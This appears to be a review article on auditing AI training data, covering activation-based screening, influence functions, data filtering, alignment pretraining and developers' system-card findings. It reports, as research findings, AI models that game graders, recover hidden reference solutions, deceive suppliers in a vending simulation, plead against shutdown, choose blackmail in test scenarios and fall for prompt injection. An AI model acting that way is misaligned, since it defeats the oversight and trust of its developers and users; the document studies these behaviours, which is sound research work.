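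They also tried to predict how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts. Harmless instructions with no safety content raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. A second set of instructions, which did discuss safety, raised it only to 41.85%, while the method predicted 47.25%. But subtracting twice that set's average gave 48.00%, slightly more than adding it. If the average captured the effect of training on the data, subtracting it should have lowered the rate, so in this case the method may simply have disturbed the model.

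### Comparing training responses with the model's own

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a dataset against one named trait, such as flattery. The auditor first collects responses from the model that show the trait and responses that don't, and averages the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives the trait's direction:

*d* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / ‖*m*₊ − *m*₋‖

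Here *m*₊ is the average with the trait, *m*₋ is the average without it, and dividing by the length of the difference gives *d* a length of 1. Projecting a response's activations onto *d* measures how far they point in that direction.

To screen a dataset, the auditor has the untrained model answer the same requests. The score for the dataset is the average of

(*a*ₜ − *a*ₒ) · *d*

where *a*ₜ is the activation for the training response and *a*ₒ is the activation for the model's own response. Suppose a training response to a nervous poet projects 5.0 on the flattery direction. If the model's own response projects 4.8, the example adds only 0.2, because the model already flatters nervous poets. Averaging the activations of the whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues do, does not make this correction.

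Chen and colleagues reported that datasets with higher scores produced larger shifts in the trait after fine-tuning. Such a correlation is useful for ranking datasets or finding suspicious examples, but it does not by itself show that a particular score is safe.

The screen also assumes that a direction measured before training keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for four traits in OLMo-3-7B, where directions from early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the traits in the finished assistant. An auditor can therefore keep using the same directions once training begins. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits this way, measuring each saved version's activations on 115 neutral prompts.

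However, a shift along a trait direction can have other causes. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned on data for a different trait. The activations of all 24 had shifted partly in the same direction, and this shared component made up about half the length of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for behaviourally opposite traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. A trait's score might therefore rise because of a change that all fine-tuning causes, and a low score for a harmful trait is not evidence that the model will acquire the opposite trait.

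Some traits have no usable direction because the model refuses to write the examples that would define it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports this problem in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly for harmful traits and failures in clinical roles, which an auditor would particularly want to measure. A full search for the best layer and strength in the same study took about 13 GPU-hours per trait, or 1,300 for 100 traits. A quick test on 20 to 40 prompts can first show which traits are worth the full search.

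### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Each pair in a preference dataset already contains a comparison. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses these comparisons to look for side effects that nobody had named in advance. The paper studies Dolci, an open dataset of 259,922 pairs, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones without using a separate reward model.

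The analysis starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations with a small number of features from a large dictionary. This dictionary had about 65,000 features, of which 128 could be active at a time. A feature may respond to refusals, for example, or to religious texts. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Features that tend to be active together form a group, which stands for a concept. This produced 814 groups.
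2. Pairs whose answers involve similar concepts form a cluster, regardless of which answer contains them. This produced 512 clusters, typically of about 400 pairs.
3. For each concept and cluster, the researchers measure how much more often the concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
4. They subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset, keep the results that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank them.

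If *u* is the third step's measure for a single pair, the score is

Δ = (average *u* inside the cluster) − (average *u* outside it)

Suppose a cluster has 400 pairs about weapons. In 100 of them only the preferred answer is a refusal, and in 220 only the rejected answer is. The average of *u*, simplified to a single refusal feature, is (100 − 220)/400 = −0.30. If the average elsewhere is 0.05, Δ is −0.35, and the auditor can predict that training will make the model refuse fewer requests about weapons. The auditor subtracts the average elsewhere because preferred answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make almost any concept appear in them more often.

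Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after DPO. Predicted changes in the concepts matched the actual changes with an *R*² of 0.9. A second version of the analysis, which looks for changes in response to particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. Rare behaviours are harder to predict, since one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from the dataset's own prompts and describe changes in features, which an auditor still has to translate into behaviour.

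The most serious finding was that Dolci often rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. Tests confirmed that models from 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after DPO, although the largest used a different preference dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so some of the change was an improvement. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the work, describes pairs in which a fictional setting serves as an excuse. In one, the user imagines a world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in an illicit substance. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected one refuses.

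The same problem appears outside Dolci. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. This may be because people prefer answers to refusals.

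The analysis also found problems a developer would be unlikely to test for. After DPO, the model praised users for meaningless physics theories, although its scores on general flattery tests barely changed. It also added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. One cluster rewarded detailed fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

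To repair the loss of refusals, the researchers tried removing examples and altering activations during training, but changing the reward worked most consistently. If *r* is the original reward and *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept, the new reward is

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

A positive *λ* reduces how much the model gains from learning the concept, while a negative *λ* increases it, so the researchers could use a negative value to strengthen refusals beyond what the data taught. The repaired models refused more harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability.

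Repairs for behaviours tied to particular prompts were less successful. Four of these behaviours became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Deleting the fan fiction examples did not fully prevent the model from becoming more likely to write fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, which may explain why. An audit of one dataset can miss the source of a behaviour if the model first learned it from another.

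Goodfire sells a product based on these methods and presents a test with planted examples about goblins as proof that it can find and fix a fault. In the paper's experiment, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of the trait, so the experiment tests the repair better than the search. The search also depends on the dictionary, which captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci, and the search can miss a concept that the dictionary lacks.

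### Tracing a behaviour back to its documents

Data attribution takes an output from a trained model and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The best-known tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It estimates how the model's weights would change if the training data contained slightly more of one document, and how that would change the probability of the output.

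For a document *z*, an answer score *f* and weights *θ*, the influence is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The first term, ∇*f*, describes how the answer score changes as each weight changes. The last term, ∇*L*, describes how the model's error on the document changes as each weight changes. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error on all the training data curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the error on the rest of the data, so one document has little effect.

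Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇*f* = 2, ∇*L* = −0.8 and *H* = 4. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.8) = 0.4. Adding one more copy of the document to a dataset of 1,000 documents would raise the score by about 0.4/1,000, or 0.0004. If *H* were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large.

For a model with 52 billion weights, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that treats each layer separately and breaks its part of *H* into much smaller pieces. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, while the largest in earlier work had 300 million. The method also requires ∇*L* for every document searched, which for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. The researchers spread this computation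 across dozens of questions but still searched only a fraction of the corpus.

In one case, Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's plea not to be shut down to the training passages that most influenced it. For a model with 810 million weights, these passages merely shared phrases with the plea, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating similar scenes, not planning to survive. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so deleting the few most influential ones might not remove the behaviour.

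They also warn that the formula describes small changes around the finished model and may miss larger reorganisations during training. They analysed only pretraining, although the assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned model. Later tests have been less favourable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, since a change in the weights does not always produce a corresponding change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found only a weak match between influence scores and the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

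High scores can also mislead an auditor about what caused a behavior. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. If a model is rude about football, for example, the highest-scoring documents might be about football but polite. Earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check for this.

Recent work has mainly reduced the compute that attribution requires and made it easier to run. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to reproduce the influence rankings of a larger one, so that an auditor can score a large dataset without computing ∇*L* for every example. A small model trained this way will also tend to reproduce errors in the rankings. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability methods to improve accuracy and speed, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library for attribution in large language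 models. *Influcoder* reports that influence methods consistently outperform simpler ones at finding toxic examples and the sources of factual claims. For choosing good training data, a method based on activations can do better at larger scales.

### Cost, access and what the auditor must already know

| Method | Main cost | Access | Must the auditor name the behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
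| Mean-activation injection | Reading a sample of the data and answering test questions | Activations, before training | Yes, to write the test questions |
| Persona vectors | Finding a direction for each trait, then generating the model's own response to each request | Activations, before training | Yes, as a trait the model is willing to show |
| Concept-level analysis | Training a sparse autoencoder once per model, then reading all the pairs | Activations, before training | No, but a person must recognise which results matter |
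| Influence functions | Approximating *H*, then computing ∇*L* for each document | Weights, after training | Yes, but only once the model has shown it |

All four methods need access that companies rarely give to outsiders, so the developer of a closed model could use them, but a customer who fine-tunes it could not.

Concept-level analysis is the only one of the four that can suggest a behaviour nobody had thought of, but it works on preference data and may not detect a trait hidden in lists of numbers. For subliminal learning, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that no one has validated a way to screen data for an unknown trait before training a real model. After training, the auditor can look for words that have become unusually probable. This almost always found the hidden trait when it was a preference for a particular word.

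For small datasets, it may therefore be better to train a disposable copy of the model and test it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mean-activation injection took 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning, but saved only 21 minutes to just under two hours on a single GPU. A trained copy would have revealed the fall in the preference for New York, and the auditor could then have questioned it about anything else. Predicting the result is more useful when training takes a lot of compute, as it does with 260,000 preference pairs and a model of 70 billion parameters.

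## Experiments that change the data and retrain the model

Finding a problem in a dataset helps a developer only if fixing the data also fixes the model. Researchers test this by adding or removing documents, training a new model on the result, and comparing it with a model trained on the original data. They choose the documents with a particular fault already in mind, so their experiments show what a developer would gain by acting on a correct audit, but not whether an auditor would have found the problem.

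### Removing dangerous knowledge

Two groups published filtering experiments in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to keep models from learning about weapons of mass destruction (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They used a small language model to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained a model from scratch on an equally large set of documents that had passed the filter.

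On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless science, general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code did not drop significantly. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report what share of the documents they removed. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove.

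Chen and colleagues discovered a problem with their best-performing filter only by retraining the model, which is a warning to auditors. They had compared several classifiers on documents written by AI models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best. But when they added it as a second step after the smaller classifier, the retrained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the AI-written test documents were too unlike real ones.

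In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download, so users can fine-tune away any safeguard. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to re-examine the documents flagged in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents.

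Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice questions, so the researchers first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues took their questions from the same benchmark, so some of their model's 8.7 points may also have come from clues in the answer options.

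The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a lack of computing power would stop few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, since the dataset they used for the attack was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

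Filtering the training data did not stop a model from using dangerous information that appeared in its prompt, which could happen if the model had a search tool. A safeguard added after pretraining helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put dangerous information in its prompt.

A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that this gives a better trade-off between safety and usefulness and becomes more effective as models grow. But a sufficiently capable model might still learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses.

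O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the documents. A model needs no such facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. As evidence, they point to the models in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on data filtered for harmful content but did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The explanation is speculative, but it fits the earlier finding that toxic text in pretraining can make toxic output easier to suppress.

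### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining corpora contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model learns from them how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model:

- one on ordinary data
- one on data without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the main corpus
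- one on ordinary data plus invented documents about AIs that misbehave
- one on ordinary data plus invented documents about AIs that behave well

The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but not about situations like those in the second.

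| Training data | First set, before post-training | Second set, before post-training | First set, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Before post-training, the good examples lowered the rate on the first set by 36 percentage points, and 22 points of that difference remained afterwards. The difference also remained after further fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions. Adding the examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

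These results do not show that ordinary data gives a model a tendency to misbehave. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so a score of 45% may mostly reflect a small model that tends clearly toward neither. The good examples also closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction about virtuous AIs, the effect was much weaker. They trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

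In the third row's experiment, documents about misbehaving AIs made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. An auditor who deleted those documents would have made the finished model worse. But when the researchers added similar documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. Whether a document does harm can therefore depend on when it appears in training and what training follows.

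Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four then showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers on other subjects.

All three filtering experiments ran only one round of filtering and retraining, so they do not test Young's proposal to repeat the cycle with each new model as the filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues repeated such a cycle, but with image captions and a filter for mismatches. A small test on text would be affordable. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models cost about $35,000, so four rounds would cost about $140,000 plus the cost of filtering.

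### How easily later training overrides the documents

Companies can add such documents in midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning data if they were first trained on different documents. An auditor who saw only the fine-tuning data could not predict the difference.

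Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this effect is. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships. The charter sometimes requires a ship other than the cheapest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

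The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit above the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still knew the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as much as before, so an auditor who only questioned the model would probably have missed the change. An auditor who read 100 random examples would have had an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 164, but would also have had to know the charter and realise how much a few exceptions mattered.

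The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the other two raised one model's rate of following them from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%.

OpenAI investigated the same approach in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the benefits appeared in tests that resembled the documents but disappeared in more realistic tests or after the model had learned to reason at length. The strong result from Tice and colleagues, whose post-training did not include reinforcement learning, may therefore not hold in commercial models, which go through much more post-training.

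### When the model produces its own examples

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset for an auditor to read, because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it trains. Before training, an auditor can inspect only the tasks, their instructions, and the graders that score the attempts. Once training begins, the auditor can also read a sample of the transcripts of those attempts.

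Finding no cheating in a sample of early transcripts is weak evidence that the model won't learn to cheat. If a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. If cheating earns a high reward, it may soon appear in every transcript, but by then the model has learned it. An auditor would have to keep sampling throughout training, and could save effort by first finding the fault in the grader that rewards cheating.

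To study what happens when a grader is faulty, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. The instructions hinted at how to cheat. At ten minutes per problem, an auditor could check all the tests in about 17 hours.

The models that learned to cheat eventually did so in almost every attempt, and they also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment scores rose as cheating became more common. They did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, including those where the researchers had repaired the programming tests.

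Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved their behaviour in areas the training did not cover.

### The same cheating with different instructions

In other runs, Jose and Stastny added instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. In one version, they told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. Context had a similar effect in the insecure-code experiments, where harmful behaviour spread less when users had asked for flawed code for a class. An auditor who read only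 the model's solutions could therefore misjudge the effect of training on them.

Developers cannot always control the instructions, because someone else may train the model later. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to express this view and defended it when challenged.

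After learning to cheat, however, the model trained on the documents was more misaligned than models that had never seen them. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. An auditor who had read the documents and questioned the model would probably have predicted the opposite.

Other documents did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny trained a model on text that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, and after the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way more often. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. But they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a much larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked better.

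The charter documents had much less influence on the model's choices when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples and did not let the model reason in writing. A model with the documents had a 34% advantage over one without them after fine-tuning, and an 8% advantage after reinforcement learning.

The benefit of permissive instructions is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the instructions produced no measurable improvement in the models tested.

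## What developers have found in their own training data

Developers of commercial models rarely publish retraining experiments like these. More often, they report something they noticed in their own training, usually in a system card, the document on safety and ability that accompanies a new model. These reports cover models that people use, but the findings are self-reported, and most lack a control, a second model trained the same way except for the suspected cause.

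### The training that Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.8

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026). Andon Labs, an outside company, tests models in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email and setting prices. Earlier system cards had reported worrying behaviour in this simulation, but Andon Labs found no clear instances of it in Opus 4.8.

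Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in training. Opus 4.7 was trained on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues call the training a dataset, but Anthropic mentions it while discussing "training environments", so it probably consisted of tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic does not describe the tasks, but one guess is that they rewarded profit and therefore also rewarded bluffs that got a better price from a supplier.

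The explanation also leaves out how and when Anthropic made the discovery, although it must have been before the company finished training Opus 4.8. It doesn't mention a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the tasks, and Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute for one because a new version normally differs from the last in many ways.

Some results got worse. The table includes two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. Both figures are for models that reason before acting and have no extra safeguards.

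| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful injection attempts, controlling a computer | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Successful injection attempts, using a web browser | 40.0% | 31.5% |

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The removed training had apparently taught useful skills along with dishonesty, and Anthropic lost both by deleting it. The company says it is working on training that improves business ability without teaching dishonesty.

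The loss of training against adversarial agents may also help explain why more attacks on computer use succeeded. In this test, safeguards lowered the success rate for Opus 4.8 only to 5.11%, compared with 0.61% for Opus 4.7, although Anthropic states in its summary that the safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the browser test, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

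Honesty improved on several tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Overconfidence fell tenfold on another test. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article about the release, concludes that removing the business training accounts for at least part of the gain in honesty. Anthropic itself connects the removal only to behaviour in Vending-Bench.

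The behaviour of other versions suggests that the business training was not the only cause. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of an earlier card, lists price collusion, deception and false claims by Opus 4.6, which earned $8,017 in the same simulation. Opus 4.6 may have had similar training, or the instruction to run a profitable business may be enough to cause such behaviour. The problem later returned in Opus 5, which invented bids from suppliers and reached a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That test involved competing businesses, so the balance may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

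### Reviewing what a model does during training

The Opus 4.8 card also has a section called "Training data review", which covers transcripts of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning rather than documents. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised them recursively, much as Wu and colleagues' model summarised novels, and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

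The main finding was that Opus 4.8 seemed to mention graders and hidden tests more than earlier models had. In about 0.1% of attempts, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula from a known baseline score and optimised for that formula, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

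The reviewers also found familiar kinds of cheating and carelessness. For example, the model recovered reference solutions from a project's version history and invented missing inputs without telling anyone. They saw no sign of a consistent goal beyond solving the task at hand.

At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300,000 transcripts would contain about 300 cases of speculation about graders. That would be enough to show the different forms it takes, but only a model could read the whole sample. Anthropic considers the speculation a worrying trend, but the evidence for a trend is weaker than the evidence that the speculation occurs, because the comparison with earlier models rests on anecdotes.

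Transcripts also show only what the model writes. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the model's internal activity showed awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. Knowing about a grader is less serious than trying to exploit one, so the 5% and the 0.1% measure different things. Still, a reviewer who read only the text would underestimate how often the model took the grader into account.

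The reviewing model was less capable than the model it reviewed and was the version with the known honesty problem. The section does not estimate how many worrying transcripts the summaries missed. Anthropic could measure this by planting transcripts with known problems. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation tests whether its working oversight systems would catch an AI directed to sabotage research.

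Anthropic has repeated this review. An earlier Anthropic card combines the review with a section on reward hacking, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, devotes about three pages to the review. These reviews check for bad behaviour during training but do not audit the documents and examples the model learned from beforehand.

### Failures traced to blocks of open data

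Outside researchers can investigate training examples when a developer publishes them. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its chat model Tülu 3, including 940,000 requests with responses. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this collection to trace odd behaviour to its source. They point out that developers assemble post-training data from blocks, each intended to teach one thing, and that a block can also teach accidental patterns. For example, if the requests in a coding block happen to use formal language, the model may learn to answer formally worded requests with code.

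Tülu 3 learned to sometimes write code for people who had merely used elaborate vocabulary. To find the cause, Murray and colleagues had a language model list ten properties of every request and ten of every response in the training data. Their tool, TURF, takes a faulty answer and finds the 1,000 response properties most similar to the feature that makes the answer wrong. It then counts the properties that the corresponding requests share.

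For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came with highly formal requests. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. An auditor could have found this pattern by counting words in each block, but would have needed a reason to count "elucidate".

A mathematics block that made up 6.8% of the examples caused a more serious fault. In this block, 23% of requests contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data, and 65% of responses used a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it made up the library's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though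 that stage rewards correct answers.

Murray and colleagues tested one explanation by retraining, so their evidence has a control that Anthropic's account lacks. Tülu 3 tended to deny true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not. The researchers suspected a block of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge users. In about 250 of them, the response correctly rejects a question with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane.

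They trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing some of the 250, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, reduced false denials. Removing the whole block of 11,000 reduced them further, so other examples in the block had also contributed. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Unlike the removal of Anthropic's business training, the repair lost little of what the data was meant to teach.

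All 250 examples are correct, and they make up less than 0.03% of the collection. A random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them almost half the time, and a reader who saw one would have no reason to object. A reader could find the fault only by grouping the questions by wording and noticing that the answer is always a denial. The Dolci preference data had a similar fault, which researchers found when they compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

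These findings concern Tülu 3's training on examples. The retrained models did not go through full reinforcement learning, which Murray and colleagues found can strengthen or weaken such habits. The study also covered only single answers, not longer conversations.

For closed models, the researchers could look for similar failures but not for their causes. Their search tool, SURF, writes 360 prompts per round by combining properties such as "asks a yes-or-no question", and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. To weight a property for the next round, SURF adds up the scores of the best prompts that contain it. If a property appears in prompts that scored 91, 80 and 73, its weight is 244, and SURF is more than three times as likely to choose it as a property that appears only in the prompt that scored 73.

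The search found strange failures in all the commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. When another user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. At the end of the search for needless contradictions, 52% of the prompts for Haiku 4.5 produced one, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. These prompts were selected for causing trouble, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users meet such failures. Rephrased versions of the prompts usually still failed at rates in the tens of percent, so the failures did not depend only on exact wording.

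Murray and colleagues think accidental patterns in training data cause these failures too. The results for Tülu 3 make this plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

### Whether laboratories use scalable oversight in production

The same secrecy makes it hard to know which oversight methods companies use. Bodkin and colleagues claim that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, but they give this only one sentence and cite no survey. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a protocol.

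Companies use AI feedback and AI critics. In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced many human raters with a model, and Anthropic writes that its current constitution plays a crucial role in training. To test Opus 4.8 against this document, the company had Opus 4.7 grade about 1,000 conversations on 15 qualities. Anthropic says the grading standards are concrete enough to use directly as a training signal, but it does not say there that it uses them this way. It also warns that the grades may reflect the grader's biases.

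Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, whether a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 card's alignment section was misleading, and gave it access to many internal discussions. The model reported no false statements, but objected that no test had specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 games its training. Anthropic broadly agreed. Such a critic may not be independent, because the model tended to find the previous card's review and produce a very similar one unless instructed to avoid it.

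Software development provides more examples, including Anthropic's automated code reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read the first copy's output. They also describe a process at Anthropic that relies on automatic reviews, with people handling only the exceptions.

These uses contradict the claim if scalable oversight includes all AI help with supervision. The review of training transcripts comes closest to the research methods, because recursive summaries let a few people supervise far more material than they could read. None of these accounts contradicts the claim for debate, or for amplification as Christiano and colleagues designed it. OpenAI's CriticGPT is a borderline case, since the researchers used it to check existing training data but did not train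 a new assistant on the corrected reviews.

A laboratory may also use a method without publishing it, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none. More seriously, the published accounts seldom measure whether the AI help works. One exception is Anthropic's estimate of the share of past bugs its code reviewer would have caught. In experiments, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with an answer key. A comparable test in production would require faults the company already knew about.

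### What outsiders can check

An outsider with the complete training data can do everything that Murray and colleagues did, including retraining the model. For most commercial models, though, the main public document about the data is a summary required by the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. The sources of the data include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed and other private datasets, users' conversations, scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts, and material generated by other models.

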